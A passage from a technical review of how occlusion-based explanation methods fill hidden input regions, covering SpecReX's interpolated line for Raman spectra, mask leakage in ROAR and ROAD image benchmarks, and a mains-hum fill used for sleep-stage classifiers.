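With cuts at ±10, the fill removes the top of the peak and leaves a flat-topped band about 30 counts high. A classifier that responds to the total signal in this part of the spectrum would lose only a fifth of it, so an occlusion map would understate the peak's importance. Cuts at ±30 remove nearly all of the peak.

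Cutting a peak unevenly can add more signal than it removes. If one cut falls at the top of the peak and the other 60 cm⁻¹ to the right, the interpolated line slopes from 150 down to 100 counts. The area between this line and the background is 1,500 counts, while the half of the peak it replaces had an area of about 630.

The search in SpecReX makes this problem worse because it keeps a short stretch and fills the rest. If the same peak sits at 250 in a spectrum from 0 to 1,000 and the search keeps only the readings from 240 to 260, the fill climbs from 100 counts at position 0 to 130 at position 240, then descends from 130 at position 260 to 100 at position 1,000. The mutant looks like a wide tent with the tip of a peak on top. The two slopes add about 14,900 counts above the true background, nearly twelve times the area of the original peak.

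A classifier might well reject this mutant even though its most important readings are intact. SpecReX would then stop at a wider stretch, and a reader of the map would think the classifier needs more of the spectrum than it does. One remedy would be to draw the line between estimates of the background at the two cuts instead of between the readings themselves, but this requires a separate method for estimating the background, which would introduce its own errors.

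### Noisy endpoints and curved backgrounds

Noise in the two readings at its ends also shifts the line. On a background of 100 counts, each endpoint has shot noise of about 10 counts. The error in the middle of the line is the average of the two endpoint errors, so its standard deviation is 10/√2, or about 7 counts.

That is less than the noise of a single real reading, but it shifts the whole stretch together. Over a gap of 60 readings, the shift adds up to about 420 counts, a third of the area of the example peak. The noise in 60 real readings mostly cancels out, leaving only about 77 counts. The error in the line will therefore affect a classifier that averages over neighbouring readings, as many do, far more than ordinary noise will. Averaging nine readings for each endpoint would cut the error to a third, as long as none of the nine lies on a peak.

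If the background curves, a straight line misses it even when its endpoints are exact. Suppose the background is a gentle dome, 140 counts high in the middle and 100 counts high 200 cm⁻¹ to either side. A line across the middle 60 cm⁻¹ is at most 0.9 counts too low, a line across 200 cm⁻¹ is up to 10 counts too low, and a line across the full 400 cm⁻¹ is up to 40 counts too low. Doubling the gap quadruples the error. In a valley the line is too high instead, which is probably worse, because a broad excess of light looks like a broad band.

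Placing the cuts farther apart reduces the error from the sides of the peak but increases the error from the curve. In the example, cuts at ±30 keep each error below one count, so a straight line works well for a single narrow peak. It works much less well for the gaps of several hundred cm⁻¹ that SpecReX has to bridge.

### The size of the noise

Blake and colleagues add noise to bring the fill closer to real Raman data, but noise of a fixed size can match real data at only one intensity. If σ is 2 counts on a background of 100, where the shot noise is 10, the fill is five times too smooth. The difference between neighbouring readings has a standard deviation of about 14 counts in the real spectrum and about 3 in the fill. Setting σ to 10 would fix this example, but if fluorescence raises the background to 2,500 counts at the other end of the same spectrum, the shot noise there is 50 and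 the fill is too smooth again.

Preprocessing also changes the right amount of noise. Smoothing a spectrum makes neighbouring readings more alike, so independent random numbers would look too rough beside them. Dividing a spectrum by its standard deviation divides its noise by the same factor, so a value of σ in photon counts means little if the classifier receives rescaled data.

### Results on simulated spectra

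Explanations of tissue spectra are hard to judge because nobody knows for certain which peaks the classifier should use. Blake and colleagues therefore simulated spectra and chose where the classes differed. They drew a smooth curve through five random points as the background, then added peaks and Gaussian noise. They generated 10,000 spectra per class for training and 500 per class for testing and explaining.

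In the single-peak dataset, class 0 has a peak at 250 cm⁻¹ and class 1 has one at 750, and every spectrum also has a decoy peak at a random position. In the double-peak dataset, class 0 requires peaks at both 250 and 750, and class 1 requires peaks at both 150 and 650. (A figure caption lists the last peak at 750, which would mean the two classes share it.) In the complex dataset, the spectra are noisier and each class has 18 bands of varying width, but only the band at 370 for class 0 and the one at 1,100 for class 1 are informative.

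For each dataset, Blake and colleagues trained a network that combines convolutional layers with LSTM layers, which process a sequence in order and carry information along it. They did not try to optimise these networks. Accuracy was about 83% on both the single-peak and complex data, and 100% on the double-peak data.

They then compared SpecReX with three versions of SHAP: Kernel SHAP, which needs only the classifier's output, and GradientSHAP and DeepLIFTSHAP, which also use the network's internals. They counted the peaks in each method's explanation map, reasoning that a spectroscopist would have to check each one.

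| Dataset and class | Peaks that define the class | Average peaks in the SpecReX map | Average peaks in the SHAP maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single peak, class 0 | 1 | 2.20 | 276–285 |
| Single peak, class 1 | 1 | 1.78 | 277–283 |
| Double peak, class 0 | 2 | 22.62 | 279–282 |
| Double peak, class 1 | 2 | 5.46 | 279–283 |
| Complex, class 0 | 1 | 1.06 | 582–601 |
| Complex, class 1 | 1 | 10.66 | 582–599 |

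SpecReX's maps are far simpler in every row. In the examples that Blake and colleagues show, the maps also highlight the right places, although one of the two peaks in the double-peak data stands out more than the other. Some of the SHAP maps highlight the right places too, but with a lot of clutter.

SpecReX did worst on class 0 of the double-peak data, averaging 22.62 peaks instead of the correct two, even though the classifier made no mistakes on that dataset. The distance between the peaks doesn't seem to fully explain this. If each mutant keeps a single stretch, it has to keep everything between 250 and 750 to include both peaks, which could spread responsibility over a wide area. But according to the text, the peaks of class 1 are just as far apart, and its maps averaged only 5.46 peaks. The average peak counts for the two classes of the complex data also differ by a factor of ten.

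The fill could cause such differences. If a classifier already favours class 0 for a nearly straight spectrum, many unrelated stretches will be enough to retain that class, so responsibility will be scattered among them. Running each classifier on a spectrum made only of line and noise would show whether this happened, but Blake and colleagues do not report this test.

### Was it the interpolation that helped?

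Counting peaks favours smooth maps, whether or not they are correct. A map with one peak in the wrong place still gets a perfect count on the single-peak data. A map that scores every reading separately will have hundreds of peaks even if its largest scores are in the right place. This is because, in a row of independent random numbers, one in three on average is higher than both its neighbours. The SHAP versions score single readings, while SpecReX scores whole stretches, so much of the gap in the table may come from this difference.

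Later work supports this suspicion. Spectroscopy's *Addressing the AI Black Box Gap in Spectral Analysis* (2026) reports on GRASS, a method from Zhejiang Police College in China that divides a spectrum into continuous regions and applies SHAP to them. The researchers tested it on 3,000 Raman spectra of three pesticides and their pairwise mixtures. The regions it marked as important closely matched the substances' expected signatures. They did not test SpecReX or its fill, but their result suggests that SHAP can produce readable maps of Raman spectra when it scores regions instead of individual readings.

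SpecReX and the SHAP versions differ in the fill, but also in how they choose what to hide, how they turn the classifier's outputs into scores and how finely they divide the spectrum. Blake and colleagues never changed the fill alone, and they don't state which reference data they gave the SHAP versions. Their results show that SpecReX as a whole gives simple maps on these spectra. Testing whether the straight line contributed would require running SpecReX on the same spectra with three fills: zeros, a line, and a line plus noise.

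The simulation also suits the fill because Blake and colleagues added Gaussian noise to both the spectra and the fill. Real CCD spectra have shot noise, and these datasets cannot show whether the mismatch with a Gaussian fill would matter.

### A class for everything else

Every dataset has a third class, which Blake and colleagues call "everything-else", made up of spectra that lack one or all of the peaks that define the other two classes. They added it so that the networks would learn to rely on the informative peaks and ignore the decoys. It also gives the networks a suitable answer when SpecReX replaces the peak at 250 with a line, because they were trained on thousands of spectra without that peak and learned to put them in the third class.

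Many medical classifiers have no such class. In the 2023 tissue study, one of the networks only distinguished bowel cancers with microsatellite instability, a change in DNA caused by faulty DNA repair, from those without it. Its output was a number from 0 (unstable) to 1 (stable), and the usual threshold was 0.5. A blank spectrum has to fall on one side or the other. If it scores 0.7, the network classifies it as "stable", although it contains no evidence for either class.

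In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) explain that if the fully masked input already has the original class, the smallest set of pixels with which ReX can retain that class is the empty set. In the example, SpecReX would find that no part of a "stable" spectrum is needed for its classification. An "unstable" spectrum would have to contain enough evidence to lower the score from 0.7 to below 0.5, so its explanation would look larger than with a more balanced fill.

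Adding healthy tissue as a third class would not solve this, because healthy tissue has peaks too. Blake and colleagues found little visible difference between the average spectra of the healthy and cancerous samples in that study. The average spectra of the two cancer types also differed only slightly, in bands associated with fats, proteins and nucleic acids. No patient's tissue, healthy or diseased, could produce a spectrum without any bands.

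A line with some noise may be a less plausible null region in tissue spectra than in the simulated single-peak data. Much of each simulated spectrum is empty, so the line resembles its surroundings. In tissue, overlapping bands cover much of the range, so a straight stretch of 200 cm⁻¹ may look natural on its own yet be very unusual at that position.

### Plausible in parts, strange as a whole

A similar problem arises even in the simulated data, because most of a mutant is fill. If SpecReX keeps 60 of 1,000 readings, 94% of the spectrum is a straight line with noise, but every training spectrum had a background that curved through five random points. In the complex dataset, each of the two main classes also had 18 bands, and this mutant might keep only one or two of them. The mutant as a whole therefore could not be a real spectrum, even though any short piece of it could come from one.

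The networks apparently handled the blanked spectra, since SpecReX found the informative peaks in the examples shown. This fits the earlier finding that image classifiers can recognise an object from a few pixels on an empty picture. But even if the networks usually classify such inputs correctly, individual steps of the search may be unreliable. Kelly and Chockler describe a photograph of a ladybug in which a small set of pixels is enough for the class "ladybug". Restoring a few more of the original pixels changes the class to "eft", a young newt, and restoring the whole photograph changes it back to "ladybug". If a reversal like this happened early in the search, SpecReX would discard a stretch that contained the right peak.

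Hiding only one short stretch at a time would keep the rest of the spectrum real, and the straight line is most accurate over short gaps. But this can miss peaks that substitute for each other, because hiding either one alone has no effect. SpecReX keeps one stretch and fills the rest, which can detect such peaks but makes the inputs much less realistic.

### Curves, Poisson noise and real samples

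Blake and colleagues plan to replace the straight line with curved interpolation and the Gaussian noise with Poisson noise, the random variation found in photon counts. They want to find out whether more realistic fills make explanations more accurate, a comparison their first study did not make.

A curve could follow a dome of fluorescence much better than a line does, but it would probably be more sensitive to a badly placed cut. Two endpoints don't determine a curve's shape, so it has to be fitted to several visible readings on each side. If those readings lie on the slope of a peak, the curve may continue the slope and overshoot.

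Poisson noise would help mainly because it grows with the signal. At 100 counts, a Poisson distribution has almost the same shape as a Gaussian one with a standard deviation of 10, so Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is the square root of the line's height would do nearly as well. Either kind of noise has to be added to raw photon counts, because a normalised spectrum has negative values and a photon count can't be negative. The tissue study added Poisson noise before normalising when it created extra training spectra.

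In an occlusion experiment, filling in a peak before normalising also changes the height of the peaks that remain. Take a spectrum of 1,000 readings with a flat background of 100 counts, shot noise and two copies of the example peak. Its standard deviation is about 13.6 counts. If we fill in one peak, the standard deviation falls to 12.0, so dividing by it makes the other peak about 13% taller than in the normalised original. The classifier's response then reflects both the missing peak and the taller one. Normalising the filled spectrum with the mean and standard deviation of the original avoids this.

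To test SpecReX more realistically, Blake and colleagues intend to mix known biomolecules in the laboratory and record their spectra, so that the data come from a real instrument but the correct answer is known. They then want to apply SpecReX to tissue from cancer studies and ask pathologists whether the explanations are plausible. No test of SpecReX on real spectra appears to have been published yet.

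## Can a classifier tell which pixels of an image were filled in?

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. An explanation method marks the object as important, and we cover the marked pixels with grey. A grey patch on the left still shows that the object was on the left. This is an example of mask leakage, in which the position or shape of the filled region reveals the class even though the original pixels are hidden.

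Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, use this example to explain why tests of attribution maps often contradict each other. To address the problem, they fill every hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that a network cannot easily detect which pixels were filled. This method resembles the slightly noisy line that SpecReX draws through a spectrum.

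Even a mask that keeps a single pixel can reveal the class. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) applied L2X, an existing method that trains two networks together, to pictures of handwritten digits. The first network chose one pixel to keep, and the second classified the digit from that pixel alone with 96% accuracy. One pixel of ink cannot identify a digit, but its position can serve as a code. The first network could classify the digit itself, then keep a pixel in one place for every 3 and in another place for every 7.

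An ordinary classifier could not use such a code, because its training never linked the position of a fill to a class. It can still respond to an outline it learned in training, such as the black patch shaped like a grouse. Leakage is much more serious when a network is trained on filled images, as in a well-known test of attribution methods.

### Remove and retrain

One way to test an attribution map is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and see how far the classifier's accuracy falls. But accuracy may also fall because the classifier was not trained on images with filled-in pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate this effect from the loss of useful information with a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain").

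ROAR computes a map for every training and test picture. It replaces the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each picture with the mean colour, trains a network from scratch on the filled training pictures, and measures its accuracy on the filled test pictures. It repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Lower accuracy means a better map, because the removed pixels must have been important for classification.

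When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, the accuracy of a network trained on clean pictures fell from about 77% to 0.5%. A network trained on the filled pictures reached almost 64%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar fill rather than from lost information.

They also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the other 12 as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, so this worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until removal reached the informative features.

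On real pictures, choosing which pixels to remove with three common kinds of attribution map worked no better than choosing them at random. Two methods that combine maps from several noisy copies of a picture did far better, and Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods seemed to remove whole objects.

Mask leakage may also explain some of the bad scores. If a map follows an object's contours, its mask leaves a recognisable outline, and a network trained on thousands of such pictures can learn to classify them from that outline. Accuracy then stays high, so the map gets a bad ROAR score even though it found the object. When the test is reversed to remove the least important pixels first, high accuracy counts as good, so the same leakage makes a map look better than it is.

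### How much the outline reveals

Rong and colleagues separate the effect of the mask from that of the visible pixels using mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the filled picture. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class in the filled picture, which limits the accuracy of a retrained network. The first term on the right is the information the visible pixels add when the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. I(C; M) is the information about the class in the mask alone, and I(C; M | x′) is what the mask would still add when the filled picture is known.

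In the left-or-right example, the class carries 1 bit of information if both sides are equally common. Suppose the mask covers exactly the object and the surroundings are the same in both classes. The visible pixels then add 0 bits and the mask adds 1. A grey fill makes the mask easy to identify from the picture, so the last term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A retrained network can therefore classify every image correctly even though the object is hidden. With a perfectly undetectable fill, the last term would be 1 and the total would be 0, so the network could do no better than chance.

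Real masks can reveal an image's class on their own. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks and no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one variant of integrated gradients, compared with about 85% for a network given the full photographs. The masks came from attribution maps of a classifier that had been given the photographs, so they may encode that classifier's prediction as well as the object's outline.

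### Filling each pixel from its neighbours

To conceal the mask, Rong and colleagues assume that every missing pixel is a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

missing pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

The eight weights add up to one. Direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones because a diagonal neighbour is two steps away on the pixel grid. The assumption is reasonable for CIFAR-10, where the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones.

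A missing pixel's neighbours may be missing too, so the fill has to solve for all of them at once. Take a patch of three rows and four columns in which every row reads 30, 60, 90, 120. Remove the two middle pixels of the middle row and call them u and v. For u, the direct neighbours are 30 on the left, 60 above, 60 below and v on the right, and the diagonal ones are 30, 30, 90 and 90. The two equations are

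u = (30 + 60 + 60 + v)/6 + (30 + 30 + 90 + 90)/12 = 45 + v/6

v = (u + 90 + 90 + 120)/6 + (60 + 60 + 120 + 120)/12 = 80 + u/6

Substituting the second equation into the first gives u = 45 + 80/6 + u/36, so u = 60 and v = 90, which restores the gradient exactly.

If the patch contains a sharp edge instead, with rows of 30, 30, 120, 120, the same steps give u ≈ 56 and v ≈ 94. The edge is still sharp above and below the gap, but inside the gap the values rise gradually from 30 to 120.

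A larger mask gives one equation per missing pixel. If half of a 32 by 32 picture is missing, there are 512 equations and 512 unknowns. Each equation contains at most nine of those unknowns, so more than 98% of the coefficients are zero. Such a system is called sparse, and a computer can solve it quickly.

The noise prevents a simple way of detecting the filled pixels. Without it, a filter could subtract the weighted average of each pixel's neighbours from that pixel and get exactly zero at every filled position, which seldom happens in the textured parts of a photograph. Rong and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which would be about 25 of the 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. As in a spectrum, noise of one fixed size will be too strong for smooth regions and too weak for rough ones.

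### A network trained to find the fill

To test how easily filled pixels can be detected, Rong and colleagues trained a second network, with three convolutional layers, to label each pixel as original or filled. If filled pixels were indistinguishable from original ones, the network could do no better than always choosing the more common label. Its error rate would then be 30% with 30% of the pixels filled, and 50% with half of them filled.

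The detector's error rate was almost zero with a constant fill. It was much higher with the interpolated fill, though still below the theoretical limit. A fill from a generative model brought the error rate closer to that limit, but this fill sometimes added details that were not in the original image, such as new markings on a dog.

The masks in this test were randomly scattered pixels, the easiest case for interpolation because most missing pixels have visible neighbours. A solid hole would probably be easier to detect. The detector was also trained specifically for this task, so its success with a constant fill shows that the mask can be detected, but the classifier under study may not detect it. More generally, a model may treat an input differently if it can recognise it as a probe.

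A fill can match an image's colours and still be easy to detect. *IBO* (2024), which tests fills for microscope images of tissue, describes one that draws each hidden pixel at random from the image's range of brightness values. This roughly preserves the overall brightness, but adjacent pixels no longer resemble each other, so a small convolutional network should find the filled region easily.

### Rankings with and without retraining

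The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies for one of the eight attribution methods that Rong and colleagues compared. This method averages integrated gradients over noisy copies of the image. They removed the most important pixels first. The original classifier was about 85% accurate.

| Pixels removed | Constant fill, retrained | Constant fill, not retrained | Interpolated fill, retrained | Interpolated fill, not retrained |
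|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.9% | 44.1% | 69.7% | 67.7% |
| 30% | 75.6% | 22.0% | 67.3% | 54.1% |
| 70% | 73.7% | 11.5% | 66.5% | 36.9% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 10.9% | 60.4% | 24.6% |

With a constant fill, the retrained network's accuracy hardly falls as the share of pixels replaced rises from 10% to 70%, as expected if the network uses the mask to classify. Without retraining, accuracy drops nearly to the 10% expected from guessing. Interpolation narrows this gap by lowering the retrained network's accuracy and raising the other's. But a retrained network still classifies 60% of the pictures correctly after the 90% of pixels ranked most important are replaced, so either those pixels were not so important or the mask still leaks some information about the class.

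The test is meant to rank attribution methods, so Rong and colleagues compared its rankings with and without retraining, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. When removed pixels were filled with a constant value, the correlation was about 0.15 if the most important pixels were removed first and below 0.1 if the least important were removed first. Interpolation raised these values to about 0.85 and 0.95.

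They concluded that retraining was no longer necessary and called the faster test ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took 42 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 100 minutes for ROAR. With retraining, interpolation also raised the correlation between the two removal orders from around zero to about 0.6.

The results on Food-101, a set of larger photographs of dishes, were mixed. Rankings with and without retraining still correlated at about 0.8 under the interpolated fill. But without retraining, the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders fell from 0.32 with a constant fill to −0.03 with interpolation. Rong and colleagues point out that the attribution methods scored so similarly on this dataset that tiny differences could change their order, and that the two removal orders may measure different qualities.

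Researchers still use ROAD, sometimes with more confidence than these results justify. *H-Sets* (2026) tests only one order, removing the most important pixels first, on the grounds that both orders give the same results. However, the two orders gave different results on Food-101 and agreed only moderately on CIFAR-10. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports both orders on ImageNet. In one order, the scores of its method and a competitor differ by only 0.001 to 0.003 on two of the three classifiers, while scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 0.003.

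### Scattered pixels and solid holes

Interpolation works because neighbouring pixels are alike, but for the same reason it may remove very little information. In the smooth gradient example, interpolation restored the exact values 60 and 90, so a classifier that relied on those pixels would have lost no information. A map that marks scattered pixels may therefore score worse than one that marks a solid block, even if both identify equally useful evidence.

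Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed the effect of mask geometry by applying ROAR to photographs of 200 bird species and removing either random scattered pixels or a single random rectangle. With half of each picture removed, the retrained network was right 71% of the time for scattered pixels and 28% for a rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. Neither mask contained any information about the bird or the classifier, so mask leakage cannot explain the difference. A network can infer a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but a rectangle can cover a whole feature, such as the bird's head, which the network can't infer from the surrounding sky.

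They then smoothed ordinary attribution maps without using the image or the classifier again. The data processing inequality implies that this smoothing cannot add information about the classifier, but it still improved the scores in most of the 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates.

| Test | Better score after taking local maxima | Better score after Gaussian blur |
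|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

So ROAD's fill does not remove the dependence on the shape of the masks. Before any smoothing, the raggedness of the masks alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

Song and colleagues also construct a case in which a map's ROAR score improves even though the map loses all its information about the classifier. The input consists of two coin flips, and the class is the result of the first. A map marks either the first or the second flip as important, depending on the classifier. If both cases are equally common and zeros replace the marked flip, a retrained network can be right 75% of the time. Processing the map so that it always marks the first flip removes its dependence on the classifier, yet accuracy falls to 50%, which is a better ROAR score.

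This example proves that a map can score well by using information about the data instead of the classifier. Smoothing a map is not necessarily cheating, though, because if the map consists of a correct broad pattern plus random speckle, blurring adds no information but can rank the pixels more accurately. The experiment with random masks is more convincing, because a random rectangle cannot be a better explanation than random dots. Song and colleagues would keep ROAR and ROAD, but recommend reporting how ragged the masks are along with the scores.

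The interpolated fill is easiest to see when a map covers a whole object, as the best-scoring maps tend to do. Every filled value is an average of its neighbours, so before the noise is added, none can be brighter than the brightest visible pixel on the rim or darker than the darkest, and the inside of a large hole is smooth and has no texture. If the hole covers an obelisk against a clear sky, the fill is almost exactly what a camera would have recorded without the obelisk, and the outline vanishes. Among trees, the same fill leaves a smooth, obelisk-shaped column surrounded by leaves.

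Balasubramanian and Feizi tested how much a mask's outline matters by comparing object-shaped masks with broken-up versions of them. Their own masking method was less sensitive to the shape than the fills they compared it with. They considered a plainer outline, but a rectangle would also cover surroundings that should stay visible, and it might itself suggest a class such as "crate".

### Data without neighbours

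ROAD's fill needs only neighbouring values that resemble each other, so it suits spectra as well as images. If each missing reading in a spectrum is the average of the readings before and after it, the equations give the same straight line that SpecReX uses. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, argue that ROAD suits only images because its fill depends on their properties. That is too narrow, but their objection does hold for a table of patients with columns for age, blood pressure and postcode, because the average of age and postcode means nothing and rearranging the columns would change the fill.

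Park and colleagues also object to removing pixels altogether. Suppose two pictures differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. One map ranks the first pixel higher and another ranks the second higher. Accuracy drops only once both pixels are gone, so ROAR and ROAD give the two maps the same score.

They confirmed this on artificial data with 64 features, each with an average of 1 in one class and −1 in the other. Mixing increasing amounts of noise into the correct map did not change the ROAR or ROAD results. Interpolation is particularly difficult with such data because a removed feature's neighbours have the same average, so interpolating from them restores the evidence.

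Park and colleagues' alternative, GOAR, treats the attribution map as a direction and subtracts it from the whole image in increasing amounts. A generative model then makes the result look like real data again, and a new network trains on it. Without the generative step, GOAR also leaked information. The retrained network used grid-like patterns that the subtraction had left behind, and every attribution method scored worse than a random one. They acknowledge that removing pixels is acceptable if the aim is only to rank individual pixels.

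For tables, they compared GOAR with EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues developed to detect hidden codes like the one in the digit experiment. EVAL-X trains a separate network on inputs with a random half of the features hidden, so the mask reveals nothing about the class during training. This prevents the network from learning a code based on positions, but an explanation can still encode the answer in the features it keeps. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows this with film reviews. Its explanations used only the classifier's predicted label and how strongly each word is associated with that label. With ten tokens (words or pieces of words) kept per review, they reached an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%.

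*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids the need for a fill by restoring pixels instead of removing them. It uses a classifier trained to give a particular answer whenever a small trigger appears in the picture. The test takes a picture with the trigger and replaces the pixels that the attribution map marks as important with those from the clean original. If the map marks the trigger correctly, the result is the original photograph, so there is no filled region to detect. Because the tester must plant the trigger, the method cannot check an explanation of an ordinary photograph.

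## What does an empty signal look like for a given instrument?

ROAD's weighted averages and SpecReX's noisy line both fill a gap using the readings around it. If an occlusion method hides an entire channel, no such readings are left, and the fill has to come from knowledge of what the instrument records when nothing of interest is happening. A Raman spectrometer records background and shot noise, an electrode on the scalp picks up interference from the power supply, and a telescope pointed at an ordinary star records a nearly constant brightness. Researchers in several fields have used or proposed blanks like these as fills, but a blank that is realistic for the instrument can still shift the classifier's output toward a particular class.

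### Mains hum in sleep recordings

In *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers* (2023), Ellis, Sendi and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise stages of sleep from three electrical signals: brain waves (EEG), eye movements (EOG) and muscle activity under the chin (EMG). The recordings come from a 1994 study of the sleeping drug temazepam, described in PhysioNet's *Sleep-EDF Database Expanded* (2013). Twenty-two people with mild difficulty falling asleep wore a small transmitter for two nights in hospital, one after taking the drug and one after a placebo.

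Ellis and colleagues cut the 44 recordings into 42,218 samples of 30 seconds. Each sample has 3,000 readings per channel, taken at 100 readings per second. The network assigns a sample to one of five classes: awake, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, or one of three increasingly deep stages of non-REM sleep, NREM1 to NREM3.

To find out how much the network relied on each signal, Ellis and colleagues replaced one channel throughout the test set and counted how many samples changed class. Earlier studies had used zeros as the replacement, but they object that a row of zeros is highly irregular for an electrode. Lights, power lines and nearby electronics add a 50 or 60 Hz oscillation called mains hum, and an electrode that isn't working properly may record nothing else. The researchers therefore used a 50 Hz sine wave with an amplitude of 0.1, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.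 They reason that hum is so common that a classifier should learn to ignore it.

This reasoning has a gap. A network can learn to ignore hum on top of brain waves, because the brain waves still determine the class, but it may still favor one class when the input is only hum.

The fill is also very quiet. Ellis and colleagues rescaled each channel of each recording to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The fill's standard deviation should be about √(0.1²/2 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.12, or an eighth of the channel's. In REM sleep the chin muscles are almost inactive apart from brief bursts, so a quiet muscle channel is evidence for REM. In NREM2 and NREM3 the eyes barely move, so a quiet eye channel is evidence against REM. Zeros have the same problem, as they did in the oesophagus recordings where low pressure was itself the symptom, so adding hum makes the fill more realistic without making it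 less informative.

### Does a larger effect mean a better fill?

The two fills mostly agreed on which signal mattered most. This was the EEG for every stage except NREM1, where it was the EOG. Ellis and colleagues also tried layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output backwards through its layers and needs no fill. This method also generally ranked the EEG first. If the aim is only to rank the three channels, zeros may be good enough.

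In several comparisons, the hum fill changed the classifications significantly more than zeros did, which Ellis and colleagues take as a sign that fills adapted to the instrument are useful. Some of these differences may be due to chance. With three channels and 25 combinations of true and predicted stage, 75 comparisons are possible, and about four of them would be significant at the 5% level even if the fills were equivalent.

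A larger effect isn't necessarily more accurate. Both fills replace the whole channel and remove the same information, so any difference between their effects must come from what they add.

Suppose the network classifies 100 NREM2 samples correctly, and the eye and muscle signals alone would justify keeping 60 of them in that class. If 70 remain when zeros replace the EEG and 40 remain when hum replaces it, then zeros push 10 samples towards NREM2 and hum pushes 20 away from it. Hum has the larger effect, because it removes more samples from the class, but its result is further from the correct value. If 80 remained with zeros and 60 with hum, hum would again have the larger effect, but it would be the neutral fill. The size of the effect therefore cannot distinguish these cases, because the correct value is unknown in practice.

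One way to estimate how much a classifier relies on a channel is to train a new network without that channel. *Multichannel Polysomnographic Sensor Fusion for Automatic Sleep Stage Classification* did this with a different sleep classifier. Training without the two EEG channels lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 85.6%, and balanced accuracy, which gives each stage equal weight, from 78.5% to 63.3%. This method needs no signal to fill the missing channels, but the new network can learn to get more out of the eye and muscle signals than the original did, so it may underestimate how much the original relied on the EEG.

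### A sine wave sampled twice per cycle

A further problem with the hum fill follows from a short calculation that Ellis and colleagues do not make. A 50 Hz wave completes 50 cycles per second, and their data have 100 readings per second, so there are exactly two readings per cycle. Reading number n falls at n/100 seconds. If φ is the phase, meaning the point in the cycle at which the readings start, the value of the wave is

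0.1 × sin(2π × 50 × n/100 + φ) = 0.1 × sin(πn + φ) = 0.1 × (−1)ⁿ × sin φ

The readings therefore alternate between two values whose size depends entirely on the phase. A phase of 90° gives 0.1 and −0.1, and a phase of 30° gives 0.05 and −0.05. At a phase of 0°, every reading falls where the wave crosses zero, so the hum disappears from the readings.

The simplest way to program a sine wave is to start it at a phase of 0. Ellis and colleagues don't state the phase they used or link to any code, so it is unclear whether their fill contained any hum. If it contained none, they compared zeros with plain Gaussian noise, and the noise caused the larger effect.

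Real hum would not produce a steady alternation either, because the mains frequency drifts slightly. When it is at 49.98 Hz, the readings shift slowly along the wave, so the alternation fades and returns every 25 seconds. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that their fill is a simple simulation and that real hum has a more complex spectrum around 50 Hz.

We also don't know how much hum was in the network's training data. Ellis and colleagues did not filter the recordings, but the recorder may have done so. Recorders often weaken frequencies near and above half the sampling rate, here 50 Hz, to keep higher frequencies from appearing as false lower ones. PhysioNet describes the transmitter's signal quality as very good but does not list its filters. Plotting the strength of the recordings near 50 Hz would show whether they contained any hum that the network could have learned to ignore.

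Many other sleep datasets contain no 50 Hz hum. The same database includes an older set of cassette recordings that stores muscle activity as one averaged value per second, which is far too slow to capture a 50 Hz wave. In a sleep data tutorial for FieldTrip, a toolbox for analysing brain signals, every channel had already been filtered to remove 50 Hz. *Decoding information about cognitive health from the brainwaves of sleep* keeps only frequencies between 0.1 and 20 Hz. Hum would be unfamiliar to a classifier trained on data like these.

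A safer procedure is to simulate the loose electrode in the original units and then apply the same filters and rescaling used on the real data. The result still depends on how long the electrode was loose. Rescaling over the whole night would leave the signal quiet if the electrode came off for five minutes, but if it was off all night, rescaling would raise the standard deviation of the hum and noise to 1, about eight times that of Ellis and colleagues' fill.

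### Silence and the singing detector

For sound, the obvious empty signal is silence. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, tested several versions of it on a network that detects singing. The network receives about 1.6 seconds of music as a mel-spectrogram, a grid of the strength of each frequency band at each moment, and outputs the probability that someone is singing in the middle of the excerpt. They explained its predictions with SoundLIME, a version of LIME that divides the grid into ten segments by time or by frequency, hides random combinations of them and lists the three with the most influence.

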